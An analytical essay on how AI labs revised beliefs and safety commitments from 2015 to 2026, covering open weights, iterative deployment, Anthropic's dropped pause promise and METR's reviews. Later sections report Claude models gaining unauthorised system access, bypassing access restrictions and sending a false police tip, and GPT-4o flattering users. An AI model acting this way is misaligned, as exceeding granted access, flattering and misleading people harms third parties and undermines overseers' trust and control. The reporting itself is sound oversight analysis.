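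When a lab makes a change that is both supported by new evidence and profitable, an observer learns little about whether the lab follows evidence or money. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the observer initially thinks the two are equally likely. A lab that follows evidence would make the change with a probability of 0.8, and a lab that follows money with a probability of 0.7. If the lab makes the change, the probability that it follows evidence rises from 50% to only 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%. If the change would instead be expensive, and the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.1, making it would raise the figure to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%.

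A company that correctly learns what its customers want will normally make money by supplying it, so a profitable change doesn't show that a lab ignored the evidence.

### OpenAI and open research

In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and that it would share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions. Fortune (2015) reported that the founders seemed worried about AI research that was often public but ultimately served commercial interests.

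The founders' wish for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" is a value, which evidence could hardly refute. But their plan also depended on a belief about cost. Donors had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years. That forecast may have been accurate, but donations eventually fell short. In 2019 OpenAI restructured so that investors could earn a capped return, and Microsoft put in $1 billion, according to Guo, Ao and colleagues in *Anthropic*, a company profile written for investors. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited public estimates that companies like OpenAI spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone.

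OpenAI first departed from openness in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Critics called the fear overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt, as Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. The company released a partial version and then, months later, the whole model. It seems to have learned from this staged release, relaxing as it saw what people did with the smaller versions. But it then released no open language model for more than five years, when it had investors and products to protect and was also worried about misuse.

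OpenAI changed its policy again on 5 August 2025, when *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced two models with open weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model without the developer's help. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the company wanted to stop being on the "wrong side of history" while keeping its most valuable technology to itself.

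OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had given a more practical reason that spring, saying that start-ups and developers wanted models they could customise and run on their own machines (statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, 2025). heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* mentions competition from China as an apparent motive. It also reports that OpenAI postponed the release in July over security concerns, the only decision described here that didn't obviously serve its commercial interest.

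Rivals had adopted open models sooner. Meta had long favoured them, and Chinese companies were building popular ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that by August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Mozilla has long advocated open software.

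OpenAI could have used evidence to argue for releasing open models again. Withholding a model prevents misuse only until somebody else releases an equally capable one, and Mozilla estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. But the same argument would apply to OpenAI's strongest models, which the company kept closed. On 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models on the index Mozilla used were closed, and the next four were open. In October, OpenAI made GPT-6 available to everyone through its own product, ChatGPT.

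The return to open weights therefore looks mainly like a response to customers and competitors. It also falls short of OpenAI's 2015 offer to publish its research, because other researchers can use a model's weights without knowing how the developer made the model. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included full information about the training data.

### OpenAI and the sudden arrival of AGI

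In early 2025, OpenAI gave an unusually explicit account of how its view of AGI had changed. It wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a "discontinuous moment", when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

This belief determines how a careful lab should release its models. If AGI arrives suddenly, a lab can learn little about the dangerous model from today's models, and the best it can do is practise by treating weak systems with great caution. OpenAI wrote that it had done this with GPT-2. If AGI arrives gradually, each model resembles the next, so a lab can release one, see what goes wrong and fix it before the stakes rise. OpenAI calls this "iterative deployment", and concluded that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

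Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this history. He had been closely involved in the GPT-2 release, and wrote on X that none of the caution had depended on a belief in sudden AGI. The company had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, which he considered fully consistent with iterative deployment. If he is right, the people in charge of the release never had the change of mind that OpenAI described. Others at the company may have believed in a sudden leap, but OpenAI's account cites no document from the time.

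Brundage also worried that OpenAI would use this account, in which its earlier caution rested on a mistake, to make anyone who now recommends caution prove that danger is imminent. Nolan quotes him as calling this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

The evidence partly supports the newer view. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 Anthropic paper described by Guo and colleagues, found that models' overall accuracy rose steadily as they grew. But their accuracy on some tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, jumped once they reached a certain size, and developers couldn't predict which abilities would appear next. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. He doubted that the changes between OpenAI's systems would always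 be that small.

The newer view also suits a company that sells AI, because on this view each product launch contributes to safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* compares the view with a reported clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft that made at least $100 billion in profit part of the definition of AGI. A company would presumably approach that threshold by selling one useful system after another.

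In an earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and that it would then "significantly change" its plans. It named some possible harms, such as empowering malicious actors, but didn't say how much harm would lead it to do so.

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners before launching it publicly on 9 July. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), it did this because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. The delay is therefore evidence about the government's views, not OpenAI's.

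### Safe Superintelligence and the single release

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, took the opposite approach to release when he started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two colleagues in June 2024. On its website, SSI calls itself a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product". It promised no distraction from "management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company's first product would be safe superintelligence and that it "will not do anything else up until then" (quoted in GZERO Media's *What is safe superintelligence*).

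Seventeen months later, Patel asked Sutskever whether the straight shot was still the plan, and Sutskever replied, "Maybe." *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) dates the conversation to 25 November. Sutskever still saw merit in staying out of the market, where companies have to join a "rat race" and make difficult trade-offs. But he said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time to build and because he now thought it valuable for people to see powerful AI at work.

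He said his thinking had shifted over the previous year: "I now place more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance." He argued that future AI is so unlike anything people know that even most AI researchers can't imagine it, and that an essay about it persuades far less than a demonstration.

Sutskever's statement is the best example of updating among the labs' public statements. He said roughly when and why he had changed his mind, and he was under little financial pressure to do so. SSI had raised $3 billion without a product. It had reportedly rejected a takeover by Meta in June 2025, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026).

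However, he argued for the change without citing a new finding that had prompted it. Rivals had also reached this view before him. His former company had published its case for iterative deployment about eight months earlier, and Patel presented the other labs' reasoning to him during the interview.

Sutskever also made the original plan sound more flexible than it had in 2024. He said that even a straight shot would involve gradual release, and that superintelligence need not start out able to do every job. He compared it to a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job after starting it. Under that definition, SSI could release something early and still say it had kept its promise. Revisions like this are hard to date because a lab can make them without admitting it was wrong.

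So far SSI hasn't changed its behaviour. In July 2026 an investor said that it would launch a model the following month, and in late August Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that an announcement might be close. FutureSearch found that SSI had still released no model, product or paper by 25 November, 29 months after its founding, and estimated a 40% chance that it would publish nothing before the end of 2028. Sutskever appears to have changed an assumption but kept the old policy, the reverse of IBM, which once changed its products quickly but kept its old assumption about computers.

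### Meta's return to open models

Meta preferred open models early in its work on AI, though this wasn't a founding belief because the company didn't start as an AI lab. It then moved towards closed models, and back towards open ones in 2026. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer, under a permissive licence. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a long essay in favour of open AI the same day (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*).

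A much larger model followed in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters. In *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, Chen (2026) called the release a reversal and reported that Meta had given the model extra safety training and checked it against an internal risk framework.

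Zuckerberg argued that if a few companies, governments or AI systems control superintelligence, everyone else will be worse off. That is partly a factual claim, but it would have applied equally while Meta was keeping its models closed. He doesn't seem to have cited any new evidence that changed his mind.

Meta's competitive position offers a simpler explanation. Chan notes that Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, none of which had taken the same approach. A company that trails its rivals gives up less by sharing its model, and may attract developers who would otherwise use another company's. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg wanted fewer barriers to open models so that the US could compete better with China.

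He also defended distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He wrote that people should be able to learn from anything they can observe. He may sincerely hold that principle, but it also helps a lab that is behind more than one that is ahead.

### Anthropic and computing power

Some early beliefs didn't need revising. Dario Amodei has said that the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic shared two convictions, formed while making GPT-2 and GPT-3. The first was that models would keep improving as they were given more computing power, with "almost no end to this". The second was that scale alone wouldn't give models good values, so somebody also had to work on alignment.

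Events have largely supported the belief about computing power. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which could work on a complex task for several hours, according to Guo and colleagues. Mozilla reports that a successor, Opus 4.6, could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. By September 2026 Anthropic had an even more capable model, Fable 5. These gains show that progress did not stop soon after GPT-3, but they don't show how much of it came from computing power, because better training methods also contributed.

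Sutskever partly disagreed with the scaling view. He told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, in which labs all did the same thing and ran short of ideas, and that an age of research would follow. He still agreed that more computing power would help anyone who wanted to build the best system. Eight months later he accepted a large investment from the chip maker Nvidia, which gave SSI access to about ten times as much computing power. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) quotes him as saying that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up".

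Holding a belief firmly is reasonable when it has a good record. Suppose Anthropic's founders were 90% sure that more computing power would keep improving models, which is odds of 9 to 1, and that a disappointing new model is twice as likely if they are wrong as if they are right. One disappointment would halve the odds to 4.5 to 1, so they should still be about 82% sure and would be right to carry on. After four disappointments in a row, the odds would be 9 to 16 and they should be only 36% sure, so a founder who was still 90% sure would have failed to learn from the results.

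The founders don't seem to have faced a run of failures like that, so their firmness reveals little about how they would respond to one. The belief also helps to justify raising billions of dollars for chips, so a lab would have kept it whether it followed the evidence or the money. Amodei was describing his group's convictions in retrospect, after founding a company on them, so his account is weaker evidence than a document from 2020 would be.

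Labs can also test this belief often, because they find out within months whether a bigger model is better. They have far fewer chances to test whether gradual release prevents disasters, so success in revising one kind of belief doesn't guarantee success in revising the other.

### How quickly the labs moved

The table counts time from the first dated statement or action, where there is one.

| Early belief or policy | First dated | Revision | Time lag | Had rivals moved sooner? | Did it pay? |
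|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: share research freely | December 2015 | Withheld GPT-2, February 2019 | 3 years 2 months | Unclear | Later, probably |
| OpenAI: withhold language models | February 2019 | Open-weight models, August 2025 | 6 years 6 months, with GPT-2's release in between | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI: AGI will arrive suddenly | No dated statement | Early 2025 | Unknown | Unclear | Yes |
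| SSI: release nothing before superintelligence | June 2024 | Sutskever's doubts, November 2025; no release a year later | 17 months | Yes | Not obviously |
| Meta: closed models | No exact date | Open weights, August 2026 | Unknown | Yes, OpenAI a year earlier | Probably |
| Anthropic: more computing power improves models | About 2020, from memory | None | Held for about six years | Not applicable | Holding firm paid |

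These lags are not directly comparable, because each should be measured from when good evidence against the belief became available, and nobody has established that date for any of these cases. If the case for releasing AI gradually became strong only in 2025, Sutskever changed his mind within months. If it was already strong in 2022, when ChatGPT showed the public what such systems could do, he founded a company on an outdated belief.

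The labs can act fast once their leaders want to. OpenAI announced its open-weight models in March 2025 and released them in August, even after a postponement. Meta went from a small open model to a very large one in about two months. In both cases customers or competitors were pushing in the same direction, so the speed shows that the labs can respond to a market. Sutskever's case comes closest to learning without such a push, but although he has changed what he says, the policy has remained the same.

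### Why the cases can't show what culture did

A strong culture may explain OpenAI's long delay or SSI's silence, but nobody measured how far staff at these labs agreed with one another before the evidence changed. The decisions may also reflect the views of a few powerful people more than staff beliefs or company norms. SSI has roughly 50 employees, and the public knows about its change of mind only from its founder. At Meta, Zuckerberg made the case for openness under his own name.

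The choice of cases is also a problem, because it is limited to beliefs that leaders wrote down and later discussed in public. A lab that quietly dropped a belief would leave little trace. So would a lab whose staff never thought to question a belief, which is the kind of failure the theory of strong cultures predicts.

With so few AI labs, even a perfect match between strong culture and slow updating would prove little. Suppose two of four labs had strong cultures and were the slowest to update. There are six ways to choose two labs out of four, so this would happen by chance one time in six. The labs also differ in age, size, funding and market position, any of which could explain why one updated sooner than another. A fair comparison would need labs that faced the same evidence and incentives but differed in how much their staff agreed. Only a handful of companies build the most capable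 models, so there may be no such pair.

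## How AI labs have responded to evidence about risk

Evidence that a model is dangerous is harder for a lab to act on than evidence about what customers want, because acting on it may mean delaying a product, paying for safeguards or admitting a mistake in public. The labs prepared for such evidence by publishing safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model acquires them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI.

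### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used if-then rules. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the company needed stricter safeguards before releasing it. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't meet its safety requirements in time. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called this promise perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

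On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) with a version (2026) that no longer contains the promise.

| Question | 2025 version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| What if safeguards for a dangerous model aren't ready? | Anthropic won't train or deploy it | Anthropic explains publicly whether the benefits justify the risk |
| What if rivals have weaker safeguards? | A footnote lets Anthropic lower its own | Anthropic recommends strong safeguards to the whole industry, but doesn't promise to adopt them alone |
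| When does a model count as able to speed up AI research dangerously? | When Anthropic can't show that it falls short | When Anthropic determines that it could fit two years of progress into one |
| Must such a model be safe from theft by foreign governments? | Yes | It is a recommendation for the industry |

Anthropic didn't remove any safeguard already in use. It also kept a narrower promise to delay, which applies if the company is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its model is safe but Anthropic can't.

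The main reason Anthropic gave was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it also described which of its original hopes had failed. It had expected that a model crossing a danger threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, and passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards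 Anthropic had imagined for later models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The company quoted a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

### Updating, competitive pressure or both?

Some of this looks like changing views in response to evidence. Anthropic named beliefs about testing and governments, said that events had contradicted those beliefs, and changed its policy. But it described most of them in retrospect, in 2026, and the change also made commercial sense.

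In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that the dangers of other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, and that it took this position to avoid a "race to the bottom". It later loosened the position in stages. Williams and Freund report that the 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", and that the second policy, in October 2024, extended the exception to cases where any rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

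An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The remark is a candid description of competitive pressure, and also a factual argument that Williams and Freund largely accept. They add that a company that sees the problem as collective should be campaigning hard for regulation, and that Anthropic seems to be doing less than its own argument requires.

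The evidence about testing could equally have supported more caution. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, a company can assume that it is, as the 2025 version required. Anthropic says it took this approach when models came near its thresholds. Under the new wording, however, the threshold for AI research applies only once the company has decided that a model is capable enough.

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic learned something and that competition influenced its response. It kept its founding belief that a careful company does more good at the front of the field than outside it. The argument for dropping the pause depended on that belief, since a pause would do harm only if the world needs Anthropic to keep up. Similarly, Intel's managers debated for a year how to save the memory business before they could discuss leaving it.

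Critics objected as much to how Anthropic had presented the old promise as to its removal. According to Williams and Freund, many people had understood the promise as binding, and the company failed to correct them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had already reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model it classified as risky without meeting a 2023 requirement to define the next level of danger first. Anthropic had changed that requirement in the meantime, but its list of versions didn't highlight the revision.

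### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The new policy replaces the pause with a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which outsiders must review in some cases. The best-known reviewer is METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR has a stake in the general approach, since it introduced the kind of policy that Anthropic adopted. Even so, the review it published in May 2026 found that one section of the February report, about AI automating research, did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

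Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models up to 15 July. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on goals that nobody intended, as "low". The rating in February was "very low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted. To support the new rating, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other controls would probably prevent much of the harm from less severe misalignment.

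In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low. Their main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

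METR's agreement is, on balance, worrying, because METR thinks the models were safe mainly due to their limited abilities, and Anthropic's business is to make them more capable. Anthropic itself lists as a limitation that relevant abilities may change suddenly as models grow. A rating of "low" could therefore become wrong between one report and the next, and METR doubts that Anthropic would notice.

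Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto their review, though it didn't remove anything. METR had far more access for a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

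According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic this time redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers mostly have to trust its judgement. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have reached a different conclusion.

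### How Anthropic handled its models' unintended actions

In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but an outside partner had misconfigured the test environment.

In a letter to Congress, Anthropic attributed these incidents to the faulty set-up "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from this, according to a list of criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

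Blaming the set-up was more comfortable for Anthropic, because a badly configured network wouldn't cast doubt on how the company trains its models. Anthropic corrected itself in public, which counts in its favour. But it also wrote that it had described both problems in earlier reports on its models, so in the letter it had played down something it already knew.

Anthropic was slow to find some of the incidents. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a group of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these tests in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, dating from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Preparing for outside review made the company look again,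 so the review helped before the reviewers had written anything.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude had exploited a simple software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and found ways around access restrictions. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It called the real-world impact minimal. But Claude had sent a false tip to a police force in July, and the force called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

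The August Risk Report disclosed a longer lapse. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make biological weapons did not run on chats with contractors, about 133 million in all. In February 2026, during this lapse, Anthropic listed its biological safeguards among the policy's successes.

These episodes suggest that Anthropic discloses problems in unusual detail but can take months to discover them. They don't show that Anthropic has more incidents than its rivals, because a lab that searches 481 million transcripts will find incidents that a less thorough lab would miss.

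### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them. It praised poor ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In a post-mortem on 2 May, the company explained that it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influences that had kept flattery in check.

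Some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, users in a small trial had liked the model, and the company had no test for flattery. It released the model on the basis of these results, and later called this the wrong decision. Grove had seen that Intel's rule of arguing with data could also lead people to overlook concerns that the data didn't capture.

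OpenAI promised to let problems like this block future launches even when the figures looked good, which is a real change in what it counts as evidence. The withdrawal is a weaker sign of learning, since users were complaining in public and the previous version was ready to restore.

Ten days before that update, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy. The new version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment. The company also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and left it to other company policies.

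OpenAI had an agent incident of its own in 2026. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026), the president of METR, discussed a case involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and similar patterns across the industry. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic reported after the summer's incidents that they had slowed some of their training to improve safety. This is the best evidence so far that the labs will accept slower development in response to evidence about risk. However, outsiders can't easily judge how much development slowed, and the incidents had already attracted much public attention.

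Google DeepMind put the collective action argument into its framework a year before Anthropic based a new policy on it. When Google DeepMind revised the framework in February 2025, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did. Semafor reported that the chief executives of both companies had suggested that no single lab could slow down without help from regulators.

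All three labs therefore made their promises depend on what their rivals do, and they did so within about 18 months. Shared competitive pressure explains this better than the culture of any one lab, because the labs are so different. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over safety, and Google DeepMind is part of a much older company.

### Would a responsible lab notice that its approach was failing?

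Some critics of Anthropic think it is worse placed than its rivals to learn from bad news, because its staff can treat either good or bad results as support for its founding strategy. If its models behave well, staff can conclude that the strategy works. If the models behave badly, staff can conclude that AI is even more dangerous than they thought, and that a careful lab is needed even more.

A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November 2026 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the company's dropped promise to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they are unlikely to have agreed on what Anthropic should do instead. The number of signatures shows that distrust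 is widespread, but it isn't evidence about how the company's staff reason.

In his reply to Calvin, Amodei agreed that some of the examples on Calvin's list, including the letter to Congress, were mistakes. He also listed decisions that had lost the company money or goodwill, such as strict biological filters and support for California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular. But he defended the company's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top". He argued that Anthropic shows careful development is possible, and others then have to follow. He wrote that this works far better for a company at the frontier, and that he had learned this "repeatedly".

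He accepted criticism of how the company had carried out its strategy, but took experience as confirming the strategy itself. The critics would predict this reply, but someone would also write it if the strategy were working, so the reply alone can't settle the argument.

The belief implies that rivals will copy Anthropic's safeguards, and outsiders can check whether they do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will now use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own. If rivals copy retreats as well as safeguards, being at the front could lower standards as well as raise them, and Anthropic would have a reason to reconsider the belief.

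Anthropic can answer that it planned for being wrong. "Core Views on AI Safety", its March 2023 essay, sets out optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unachievable, and the company's job is to gather evidence of this and warn the world. Few companies publish the conditions under which their product shouldn't exist. However, the essay doesn't specify which findings would show that the pessimistic scenario had arrived. The promise to pause came closer, because it tied particular abilities to a particular action.

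The company also responds by publishing unwelcome findings and letting outsiders criticise them. It raised its own risk rating and disclosed the missing filters only months before selling shares to the public, when it had good reason to look dependable, though a company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose its problems. The policy gives staff the unredacted risk reports and an anonymous way to report violations, and limits agreements that could stop them raising safety concerns. These measures should help with the problem in March's model, in which an organisation loses its dissenters, but a channel for reporting violations is of little use to someone who thinks the company's strategy is wrong.

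### When commitments bend too easily

A lab can also revise its commitments so readily that they no longer constrain it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the fourth revision in the four and a half months after version 3.0 and as many as in the previous two and a half years. The August Risk Report mentions updated thresholds both for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Some of these changes may well reflect better evidence. But if a company can move a threshold as its models get close to it, outsiders can't tell whether the company is correcting the threshold or avoiding it.

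However, firm commitments also give a company a motive to misread the evidence. Anthropic argued that under its old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause, which gave it an incentive not to do so. If a pause would cost a lab $5 billion and the test results are ambiguous, the people interpreting them know what a positive result would mean for their colleagues, and even honest people could lean towards a negative one. If a positive result didn't require a pause, they could report the danger more freely, but their report would lead to less action.

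Williams and Freund were initially critical of the new policy but came to prefer it on balance. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better to be honest than to leave a promise in place that the company wouldn't follow. The slowdown in training six months later gives their view some support, since it shows that a lab can hold back without a binding promise. Anthropic made that decision itself, however, and could reverse it at any time.

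A more promising arrangement would keep firm commitments but let someone outside the lab decide when they apply. Cotra doubts that evaluators are ready for this. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a lab's training may just have taught its models to do well on the available tests. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the July models shows the difficulty. After examining a large amount of private data, METR could say only that it was plausible the models had crossed the threshold.
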